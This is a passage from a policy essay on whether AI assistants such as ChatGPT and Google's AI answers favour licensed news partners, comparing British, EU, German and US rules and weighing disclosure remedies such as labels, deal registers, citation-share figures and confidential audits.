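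If the *Ledger* opts out and then sells Google a licence, its articles return to Google's AI answers only because of the contract. The Fair Ranking requirement seems to allow this partner preference, because Google considered the contract when obtaining the articles, not when ranking them.

### What the EU now requires of OpenAI

Both British requirements bind only Google. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* confirms that ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must meet the additional duties within four months of notification, "by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December.

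The law defines a search engine as a service that searches "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the designation that ChatGPT fits this definition even though some publishers block it. Google is considered a search engine although it also indexes only a fraction of the web.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires OpenAI to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and elections. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the law names media pluralism among these risks, and argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. I think this reading is sensible, but OpenAI writes the first assessment and could define the risk more narrowly.

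If OpenAI assesses "search" as a single system, it could miss a deal that affects only partners' feeds. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Rebrean and Baranowska, 2026) offers a toolkit that treats a platform as a set of connected systems and identifies who each one affects. An assessor using it could examine the feeds, the search index and the model separately.

An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), OpenAI must release the audit report and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. If the first audit report arrives in January 2028, the public might not see either document until April 2028. OpenAI can remove confidential information, probably including contract terms, from the public versions, but it must give regulators the full reports.

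Researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. Researchers without vetted status can still get data publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. Access may be slow in practice. According to PPC Land, Germany's coordinator for the law had received eight applications for internal data by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them.

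The rules on recommender systems would help less. According to a European Parliament summary, very large search engines must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling users. But a bonus that lifts the *Ledger* for everyone involves no profiling, so users who chose this option would still see the *Ledger* ranked higher. PPC Land says that designated search engines must also disclose their ranking parameters. The Digital Services Act's main article on this disclosure, Article 27, applies to online platforms, so OpenAI could dispute that it covers ChatGPT search. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT partly a platform because users can publish their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. If the Commission agreed, the disclosure duty would be easier to apply.

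It is also unclear how far the designation extends beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. This matters for training licences, which can affect answers that involve no search.

None of these duties forbids OpenAI from favouring its partners. OpenAI could admit to a modest preference and judge the risk low, and the Commission would then have to show that the assessment or the safeguards were inadequate. That could take a long time. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, almost two years after designating it, for failing to assess its risks properly.

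### Whether Germany's media rules reach assistants

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, comes closer to a ban. It forbids "media intermediaries" to discriminate against journalism whose visibility they strongly influence. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published selection criteria without an objective reason, or if the criteria unfairly and systematically hinder an outlet. Services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany are exempt.

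On its face, the treaty would let the *Courier*'s German equivalent take its own case to a state media authority, which Britain's complaints process doesn't allow. The difficulty is whether ChatGPT counts as a media intermediary, meaning a service that gathers, selects and publicly presents other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering. ChatGPT's list of sources fits this definition fairly well, but an answer that merges five articles into three paragraphs may not. OpenAI could also argue that an answer to one user isn't a public presentation.

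A second obstacle is that OpenAI's European business is based in Ireland. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 that a member state can't impose general duties on online services established in another member state. Google, Meta and TikTok had brought the case against Austria's communications regulator. Germany can argue that protecting media pluralism is a national responsibility, but the ruling makes enforcement against ChatGPT doubtful even if it fits the definition.

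### Detecting a deal that no ranking signal names

If a developer's ranking code gave partners extra points, the developer's internal records would show it. A deal is harder to detect if it affects citations through fuller text or faster delivery while the ranking code applies the same rules to every source.

A regulator could separate these effects by making the developer rerun stored questions under changed conditions. The test could use 1,000 questions about stories that both newspapers covered. The figures below are invented, and each run keeps the changes from the runs above it.

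| Run | Answers citing the *Ledger* | Answers citing the *Courier* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal system | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| The *Courier*'s full text supplied too | 360 | 250 | 110 |
| Both papers' stories delivered at the same time | 330 | 280 | 50 |
| Any partner-specific rule switched off | 320 | 290 | 30 |

Access to full text explains 90 of the 200 answers, speed explains 60, and a rule that favours partners explains 20. The split depends partly on the order in which the changes are made, so the regulator should try several orders. Only the 20 answers explained by favouring partners would clearly breach a rule like Britain's.

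The last 30 could come from better reporting, the *Ledger*'s fame or training on its archive. Swapping the newspapers' names, as Khan and colleagues did with news articles, would show how much the name contributes, but not whether the name's effect comes from training on the licensed archive or on the open web. Training models with and without the archive could show that, though it is expensive at full size, and small models would give only a rough indication.

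Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether Google had met the British requirement, which concerns what Google takes into account in its decisions. Freshness and completeness are good reasons to rank an article highly. But if Google ranks articles higher because they arrived through a direct feed, and offers that feed only to partners, it is in effect rewarding the contract.

A reasonable test, as with Amazon's Buy Box, would be whether a publisher without a contract could realistically meet the criterion. The CMA's notes don't settle this, though its reply to Lovehoney suggests it reads paragraph 4 broadly.

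A rule against ranking by commercial relationship applies least well to training, because training can make a model prefer a partner even if nobody considers the contract when ranking sources. A rule based on effects would cover such a preference, but it could also penalise a developer whose model often cites the Associated Press for reasons unrelated to any deal.

The CMA's first checks may not be this thorough. The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's starting point, which several publishers' groups supported. Google called the audit unnecessary and inefficient, and the CMA instead asked for an implementation plan and details of Google's internal policies.

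Google must submit its first compliance report by 17 January 2027. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires the report to include supporting data and internal documents that allow the CMA to verify compliance. The detailed list of contents covers policies, monitoring and complaints, but doesn't specifically require figures on how often Google shows partners compared with similar publishers. Those figures matter because a company's system could favour partners even if its policy forbids it.

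The CMA has formal powers to gather information and can commission reports from outside experts, so it could order reruns like those in the table if it became suspicious. The European Commission can investigate ChatGPT and its related systems, and should be able to obtain similar tests. Academic researchers are in a weaker position because access to OpenAI's records doesn't necessarily let them rerun its system.

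### What strict neutrality would cost

A developer that pays for better content can fairly object to some neutrality rules. In the earlier example, the *Ledger*'s articles raised an assistant's total from 850 to 890 correct answers, and a ranking bonus then lowered it to 880. A ban on the bonus keeps the total at 890. A rule that the *Ledger* may appear no more often than it did before the deal could push the total back towards 850, leaving the developer little reason to buy the articles.

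Britain's rule is of the first kind and avoids most of this drawback. But the *Courier*'s main disadvantage remains, because the *Ledger* can still outrank it by supplying more text sooner. A regulator could go further and require developers to open their feeds to every publisher on the same technical terms.

Opening the feeds would be fairly cheap if developers didn't have to pay every publisher that used them. Many small publishers would probably supply articles for free to become visible sooner. But the developer would need to screen applicants, or a site that invents news could send it straight to the assistant. Requiring equal payment would cost much more. A developer that pays 20 publishers $1 million a year each spends $20 million, and offering the same terms to 2,000 publishers would cost $2 billion. The developer would almost certainly sign fewer deals instead.

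A ban on selling prominence could also raise the price of the deals that remain. Suppose the *Ledger* wants $6 million for its archive but would take $5 million and a better position in answers. If the developer can't offer the position, it has to pay another $1 million or go without the articles. But the cheaper deal would have given users a worse source whenever the *Ledger* displaced a better page.

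The CMA estimated that the whole Fair Ranking requirement would justify its cost even if it raised the value of Google's general search by less than 0.01%. Google replied that the CMA had understated the costs and overstated the benefits. The final decision's discussion of costs is mostly about handling complaints and assessing harm to markets, and it doesn't cover how the ban on ranking by commercial relationship might affect licensing.

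That effect could be larger because Google's rivals face no such ban in Britain. OpenAI could offer the *Ledger* prominence in ChatGPT as part of a deal, while Google could offer only money or other services. Google made a similar complaint about the Publisher requirement, arguing that parts of it could restrict Google more than its close AI rivals. The CMA replied that it is addressing problems that arise from Google's position in search. That justifies a stricter rule for Google, but the rule doesn't protect people in Britain who ask ChatGPT instead.

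## Disclosure remedies and how well they work

A disclosure rule still lets a developer favour its partners but requires the developer to disclose the arrangement to somebody. Such a rule could apply to OpenAI as easily as to Google. How much it helps depends on who gets the information and whether they can act on it. The table compares five possible rules.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who sees it | Skew it could expose |
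|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of deals | Which publishers have deals, for which uses, and how the developer pays | Everyone | None directly, but it shows researchers whom to compare and which way the incentive runs |
| Statement on ranking | Whether deals affect selection or display | Everyone | A deliberate boost, if the developer tells the truth |
| Mark beside partner sources | Which cited sources are partners | Users | Partners' prominence in a single answer |
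| Regular figures | Partners' share of citations against a baseline | Publishers, researchers, journalists | An overall preference, whatever its cause |
| Confidential access | Contracts, ranking rules, logs and internal tests | Auditors, regulators, approved researchers | Most kinds, including their causes |

### Payola law and the direction of payment

Existing disclosure laws mostly deal with sources that pay for exposure. In the US, secret payments to get material on the air, typically a record, are called "payola." Section 317 of the US Communications Act requires a station that accepts "money, service or other valuable consideration" for a broadcast to announce who paid. According to the FCC, which regulates US broadcasting, a record company may pay a station to play its records as long as the station tells listeners at the time of the broadcast.

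A companion provision covers payments that the station may not know about, such as money paid to a presenter. The payer and the recipient must both report the payment to the station before the broadcast. If they don't, they risk a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

In a content deal, the company that shows the content pays for it, rather than being paid to show it. A station that buys the right to show a film doesn't have to announce the purchase, and by the same logic OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it pays the *National Ledger*.

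One clause comes closer, although it usually lets a station air material it got free or for a nominal charge without an announcement. The station must make an announcement if the material was supplied in return for an on-air mention of a brand that goes beyond what is "reasonably related" to the material's use. If the *Ledger* gave OpenAI its articles free and got a link under each quotation, the link would be an ordinary credit. If it also got a large logo at the top of the answer, a rule like this would require an announcement. But a publisher that cut its price in exchange for prominence would probably fall outside the rule, because it would still be charging more than a nominal amount. The statute also covers only broadcasters.

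### What US regulators asked of search engines

In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven companies, including Microsoft and AltaVista, were hiding advertisements in search results. The FTC staff's reply, FTC (2002), recommended no formal action but distinguished between two practices. In "paid placement", a website pays for a higher rank, and the staff wanted search engines to label such results clearly. In "paid inclusion", a website pays to enter the index, or to be crawled more often or more deeply. The staff thought paid inclusion could help users by enlarging the index, but that search engines should prominently disclose any effect on ranking.

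A content deal can have the same effects as either practice. A feed that delivers the *Ledger*'s articles before a crawler could find them works much like paid inclusion, and a ranking bonus works like paid placement. The staff's approach would suit assistants well. Developers would explain their feeds in a general notice and mark boosted results individually. But the letter defines both practices by what websites pay. The update the staff sent to search companies eleven years later has the same limit, because its cover letter, Engle (2013), refers to results based partly on "payment by a third party".

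Another recommendation from 2002 was that search companies should not make statements that might mislead consumers about how they generate results. This applies regardless of who pays whom, for example if OpenAI boosted its partners while repeating its 2024 promise not to. US law can also treat an omission as deceptive, but the FTC would have to show that not disclosing the deals was likely to mislead reasonable users to their detriment.

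### The EU rule that comes closest, and its proposed repeal

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. If websites can pay for a better position, the search engine must explain how this works and what effect it has. It must also describe any special treatment it gives its own services or those of companies it controls.

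OpenAI's partners don't pay for ranking, as far as anyone knows, and OpenAI doesn't control them, so neither specific duty applies. The general duty is more promising because it covers any main parameter, whatever the reason for it. If a contract were one of the most important factors in ChatGPT's ranking, OpenAI would have to disclose this, provided ChatGPT counts as a search engine under this regulation, as it does under the Digital Services Act. But a small ranking boost for partners might not count as a main parameter.

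This is the closest of these laws to a rule for platforms that pay their sources, but the EU may soon abolish it. The European Commission wants to repeal it through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital regulation, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker*. LexisNexis' *EU P2B Regulation* still treats it as current law but notes the proposed repeal. EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, but they must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament.

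Repealing the P2B Regulation would also require lawmakers to amend the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the regulation to define a search engine (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*). Regulators had also just begun to use the regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* reports that Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and that Booking changed its own by a French deadline in January 2026.

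EU consumer law separately bans search results that conceal payments made specifically for a higher ranking, and the package would not change that ban. The ban covers indirect payments, so it might apply to a publisher that accepted a lower fee in return for prominence, but it wouldn't apply to an ordinary licence.

### Whether clearer labels change what people do

The best-known experiment on search labels supports clear wording. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, asked people to find three websites that sold a particular inflatable mattress, then three treatments for leukaemia. Participants searched in a browser window that showed working search results, and the researchers changed the label on the advertisements for some of them. The researchers kept data from 449 of the 723 people who finished. Most of the others had run no searches in the window, clicked on nothing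 or seen no ads.

People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked, which suggests they understood the label and weren't just scared off by it. The "Paid Advertisement" label had the largest effect on people with less education and less experience online. It reduced ad clicks by 31% among those without a college degree, to about the level of graduates.

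The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because they are adjusted for participants' age, income and other characteristics. Without the adjustments, the fall relative to "Sponsored links" is 18% and not statistically significant. The label also had no detectable effect on the leukaemia search, in which people clicked very few ads.

Labels seem to be less effective in chatbot conversations. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no statistically significant effect on the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The standard errors allow for anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

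Another of their results suggests that many people didn't take in the labels. After the experiment, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again whether to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The share who kept it fell by 5 percentage points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade without labels. If people had already taken in the labels, the later explanation should have made less difference.

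A reader can skip an ad on a search results page and click the next link. A chatbot has already chosen what to recommend and given reasons for it, and those reasons can counteract a disclosure label. News answers are more like chatbot recommendations than search ads in this respect, because the user may see no alternative source to choose.

Research on labels in AI answers has only just begun, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that there is little systematic work on the effects of disclosure. It asks people to compare answers with an ad placed before, early in, late in or after the text, with and without a "Sponsored" label. It measures which answers people prefer, but a user may well prefer an answer whose label she has misunderstood. None of these experiments tested a label for news sources that the developer pays.

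### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the classic experiment, in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from an adviser who had had a closer look. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The advisers who were paid more for high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

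Suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser who hides the conflict suggests $22, and the other person takes off $1 and guesses $21. An adviser who discloses it suggests $26, and the other person, now more suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $23. Disclosure has made her more sceptical and also more wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers feel morally entitled to push harder once they have given a warning, and they expect the other person to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure can backfire.

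Later findings are mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are inconsistent and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Partner preference would rarely be that obvious, because the *Ledger*'s article can be sound without being the best one available.

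Disclosure might make the managers who set a language model's ranking rules feel morally entitled to favor partners, though the model itself is unlikely to feel that way. Once every partner link is labeled, managers can more easily approve a small ranking bonus for partners, because the company has told its users about the deals. Salvi and colleagues' experiment couldn't have detected this effect, since the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions themselves. A regulator that introduces a label should therefore measure partners' share of citations before and after.

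### Inderst and Ottaviani on disclosed commissions

Disclosure also affects the payments themselves. In the model of Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, firms A and B sell rival products through an adviser who has a better idea than the customer of which one suits her. Each firm pays the adviser a commission per sale, fA or fB. The adviser also loses an amount w, such as a fine, when the customer buys the less suitable product. The adviser recommends A whenever the chance that A suits her better is above a cutoff:

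cutoff = 1/2 − (fA − fB)/(2w)

With equal commissions, the cutoff is 50%. If w is $10 and A pays $2 more than B, the cutoff falls to 40%.

A lower cutoff for recommending A isn't always bad. Suppose the more suitable product is worth $100 more to the customer, and A costs $20 less to make. If A has a 40% chance of being more suitable, recommending it loses the customer $20 on average (60% of $100 minus 40% of $100) and saves $20 in production costs. The best cutoff for customers and firms together is therefore 40%. The cheaper producer can afford a higher commission, so commissions move the adviser's cutoff in the right direction, but they may move it too far or not far enough.

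Disclosure reduces commissions. When customers can see that A pays a higher commission, they trust a recommendation of A less and won't pay as much for it, so raising a commission becomes more expensive. This restrains the lower-cost producer more than its rival. The table applies the model's equilibrium conditions to the example, with every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely and both firms paying commissions.

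| w, the adviser's loss from bad advice | Cutoff with hidden commissions | Cutoff with disclosed commissions | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 34.6% | 41.3% | 40% |
| $30 | 42.9% | 44.7% | 40% |

When an adviser cares little about suitability, hidden commissions lead them to recommend the cheaper-to-make product too often, and disclosure nearly corrects this. A careful adviser already recommends that product too rarely, and disclosure makes this slightly worse. In this example, disclosure helps when w, the adviser's concern for suitability, is below about $10. If the two products cost the same to make, disclosure lowers commissions but doesn't change the advice.

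Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* argues that disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but that most brokers do care about theirs. For AI assistants, that reasoning would favour disclosure on subjects where users rarely notice a bad answer, which may include news.

But the model doesn't fit content deals closely. Its customers use the commissions to work out exactly how far to trust the advice, which few ChatGPT users could do. In the model, disclosure also works by lowering the price customers will pay, whereas people who ask about the Eastmoor bridge pay nothing for an individual article. A per-use fee is more like a negative commission, since the adviser pays each time it recommends the source. If developers disclosed these fees, other publishers would be the most likely to respond, and they might cut their own fees.

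Inderst and Ottaviani also warn that firms can evade disclosure by paying advisers in less visible ways, such as training courses at expensive resorts. Content deals often include software and advice as well as money, so a disclosure rule that covered only cash would miss part of the exchange.

### Testing a "nutrition label" for an AI answer

IPPR, the think tank that audited assistants' news sources, wants standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news that show where an answer comes from and how it has been shaped. According to Tobitt, IPPR also wants users to know how assistants select sources and to have more active choice over the answers they receive.

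The comparison with food has limits. A manufacturer can measure the salt in a jar of sauce, and every jar is the same. An assistant may use different sources each time someone asks the same question, and there is no unit for how much a contract has shaped an answer. A label for the bridge question might read:

> Sources: National Ledger (licensed partner); County Highways Office. We choose sources for relevance, freshness and reliability.

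The FTC staff's 2013 letter, quoted by eWeek, sets three tests for the text label on a search ad: it must be explicit and unambiguous, noticeable, and close to the result it describes. The label "licensed partner" can pass the last two but fails the first, because readers could easily assume that the *Ledger* has met an official standard, as a licensed electrician has. The phrase also leaves unclear who pays whom.

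People seem to judge quality by labels. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 1,483 people read news, some of it labelled as AI-generated. On average, readers trusted the labelled news less, even though they didn't rate it as less accurate or fair. Adding a list of sources largely removed this distrust, but a list could also reassure users when it leaves out the best source.

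More careful wording would be:

> We pay the National Ledger for its articles. We haven't checked this one. We also found a report in the Eastmoor Courier but didn't use it.

This label makes clear who paid whom, doesn't imply that the *Ledger* is especially good, and lets the resident open the *Courier*'s report. But it can name only pages that the search returned, so it can't reveal a deal that keeps the *Courier* out of the results. It also doesn't show whether the assistant would have chosen the *Ledger* without the contract, which is what the resident would most need to know.

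Users would probably stop noticing the mark fairly soon because they would see it so often. BuzzStream's study found that 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations went to OpenAI's partners. If each news citation independently had that chance of going to a partner, 63% of answers with three news citations would carry at least one mark. Voice assistants pose another problem because they would have to read the label aloud. Manatt's *FTC to Search Engines* reports that the 2013 guidance recommends spoken disclosures that ordinary listeners can hear and understand.

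An experiment could show which wording to use. Researchers would give people an answer that cites the *Ledger*, with the correct reopening date for half of them and an outdated one for the rest. Within each half, they would randomly assign people to see no label, "licensed partner" or "we pay this publisher". Everyone could open the county's notice with one click. A good label would make people more likely to check the outdated answer without making them distrust the correct one. If 20% of people opened the notice with no label but only 12% did with "licensed partner", that label would be harmful.

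A mark therefore helps users only if its wording passes such a test. Publishers without deals have reason to fear the mark, because it might win partners more clicks. Regulators could easily check compliance from screenshots, but they would learn only that the mark was there. IPPR's idea of more active choice looks more useful than a mark, because a "show me local sources" button would let the resident find the *Courier* without interpreting a content deal.

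### A register of deals and payment types

A public register would list each partner's titles, the contract's start and end dates, whether it covers training, display or both, and how the developer pays. It should also record software or other benefits, any direct feed and any promise about placement. An entry might read: "*National Ledger*, 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2029; display only; flat fee plus software; direct feed; no placement terms."

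Few users would read a public record of content deals. It would be much more useful to researchers, who now rely on announcements and leaks to learn which publishers have deals. With start and end dates, they could compare citations before and after a deal, and they could use the type of payment to predict the direction of any bias.

Compiling the register would cost a company like OpenAI little. The serious objection is confidentiality. Developers don't want every publisher to know the highest price they have paid, and a partner may not want rivals to know how little it accepted. The register can leave out prices, because they are little help in working out the direction of any bias. Publishers without deals would still want the prices to help them negotiate, but that is a separate aim from protecting users.

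Disclosure can also polarise decisions, according to *Transparency and competition for influence* (Amaral-Garcia, Calzolari and colleagues, 2026), which studies mandatory disclosure of payments to doctors, politicians and financial advisers. When rivals pull a decision-maker in opposite directions, disclosure can help them establish separate spheres of influence. If publishers were offering developers discounts in return for prominence, a register might show the *Ledger* which developers its rivals had already won over, and each assistant could end up favouring a different newspaper. This is a weak objection to a register of ordinary content deals, because the publisher in those deals isn't paying for influence.

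### A statement on whether deals affect ranking

A statement on ranking is the easiest of the five remedies to provide, and it doesn't reveal the ranking formula. To be useful, it has to cover every step where a deal could affect the results. OpenAI could state, for example, whether partners' articles arrive through a separate feed, whether any rule raises or lowers their rank, whether the model has instructions about them, and whether they appear in special formats. It should also date the statement and update it when any of these practices change.

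A single sentence such as "we rank partners higher" might be enough for users, though they may disagree about what to do with it. In a 2002 survey cited in the FTC staff's letter, 60% of US internet users hadn't heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once told, 80% said disclosure was important. But only 30% said a clear notice would make them less likely to use the search engine, while 56% said it would make no difference and 10% said it would make them more likely to.

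A precise statement is more useful to regulators and publishers because they can test it. A developer that denies giving partners' content any bonus and then applies one risks a deception case in the United States, whether it pays the partner or the partner pays it. A former employee would also know exactly what to report. However, a developer can honestly deny favouring partners even when training on their archives has made its model favour them.

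### Figures on partners' share against a baseline

Regular figures on partners' share of news citations could reveal a preference for them that the developer doesn't know about or won't admit. The baseline should come from rerunning the same questions with partners' feeds and any partner-specific rules turned off. If their share then falls from 28% to 22%, the feeds and rules add 6 percentage points.

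An average can hide where a preference matters. Suppose half the citations are for product questions and half for politics. Partners' share might rise from 22% to 34% on products and stay at 22% on politics, which also gives an overall share of 28%. Disclosures should therefore break figures down by subject, country and language, and show separately how often partners get prominent formats.

Running costs are modest, at $2,000 a month for 10,000 questions run twice a month, assuming 10 cents an answer. Choosing the questions is harder, because a developer could pick subjects on which its partners do poorly, or tune the system to the test. An outside body should draw the questions from real use and replace many of them each time.

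Developers have a better case for secrecy when there are few partners. If a developer has only one partner newspaper in a country, the partners' share is that newspaper's share, and anyone who knew its per-use fee could estimate its income. The developer could combine the figures for small countries in the public report and give the regulator the full figures.

Publishers would benefit most from these reports, since a small newspaper can't afford to collect thousands of answers itself. Users would benefit indirectly, through journalists and regulators. But the figures don't show whether anyone got a worse answer, so the same outside body should also grade a sample of the paired answers for accuracy.

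### Confidential access for auditors and researchers

An auditor with access to the contracts, ranking rules and logs could find out why partners appear more often. For example, the auditor might find that a ranking bonus applies only to articles from a direct feed, that only partners have such a feed, and that the company launched the bonus after an internal test showed worse answers. None of the public remedies would reveal all of that.

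Without such access, outside research depends on data that companies can withdraw, as RESONEO learned when OpenAI removed the label showing where each search result came from. The audits and data requests under the Digital Services Act are a starting point, but they focus on systemic risk and may not cover content deals. A regulator could add a short list of compulsory questions, such as whether any rule names a publisher and how citations and accuracy change when the auditor switches that rule off.

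Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse this kind of access. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, inspect the systems on the developer's own computers and publish only their conclusions. A developer can reasonably insist that auditors not work for a rival or a publisher and that they protect users' conversations.

This is the most expensive of the five remedies, and users and publishers have to trust findings they can't check. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, and Cain and colleagues' experiments give little reason to think disclosing it would be enough. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work. The auditor should then publish the size of any partner preference and its effect on accuracy, even if the contracts stay secret, so that the *Courier* and its readers can tell whether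 they have grounds to complain.
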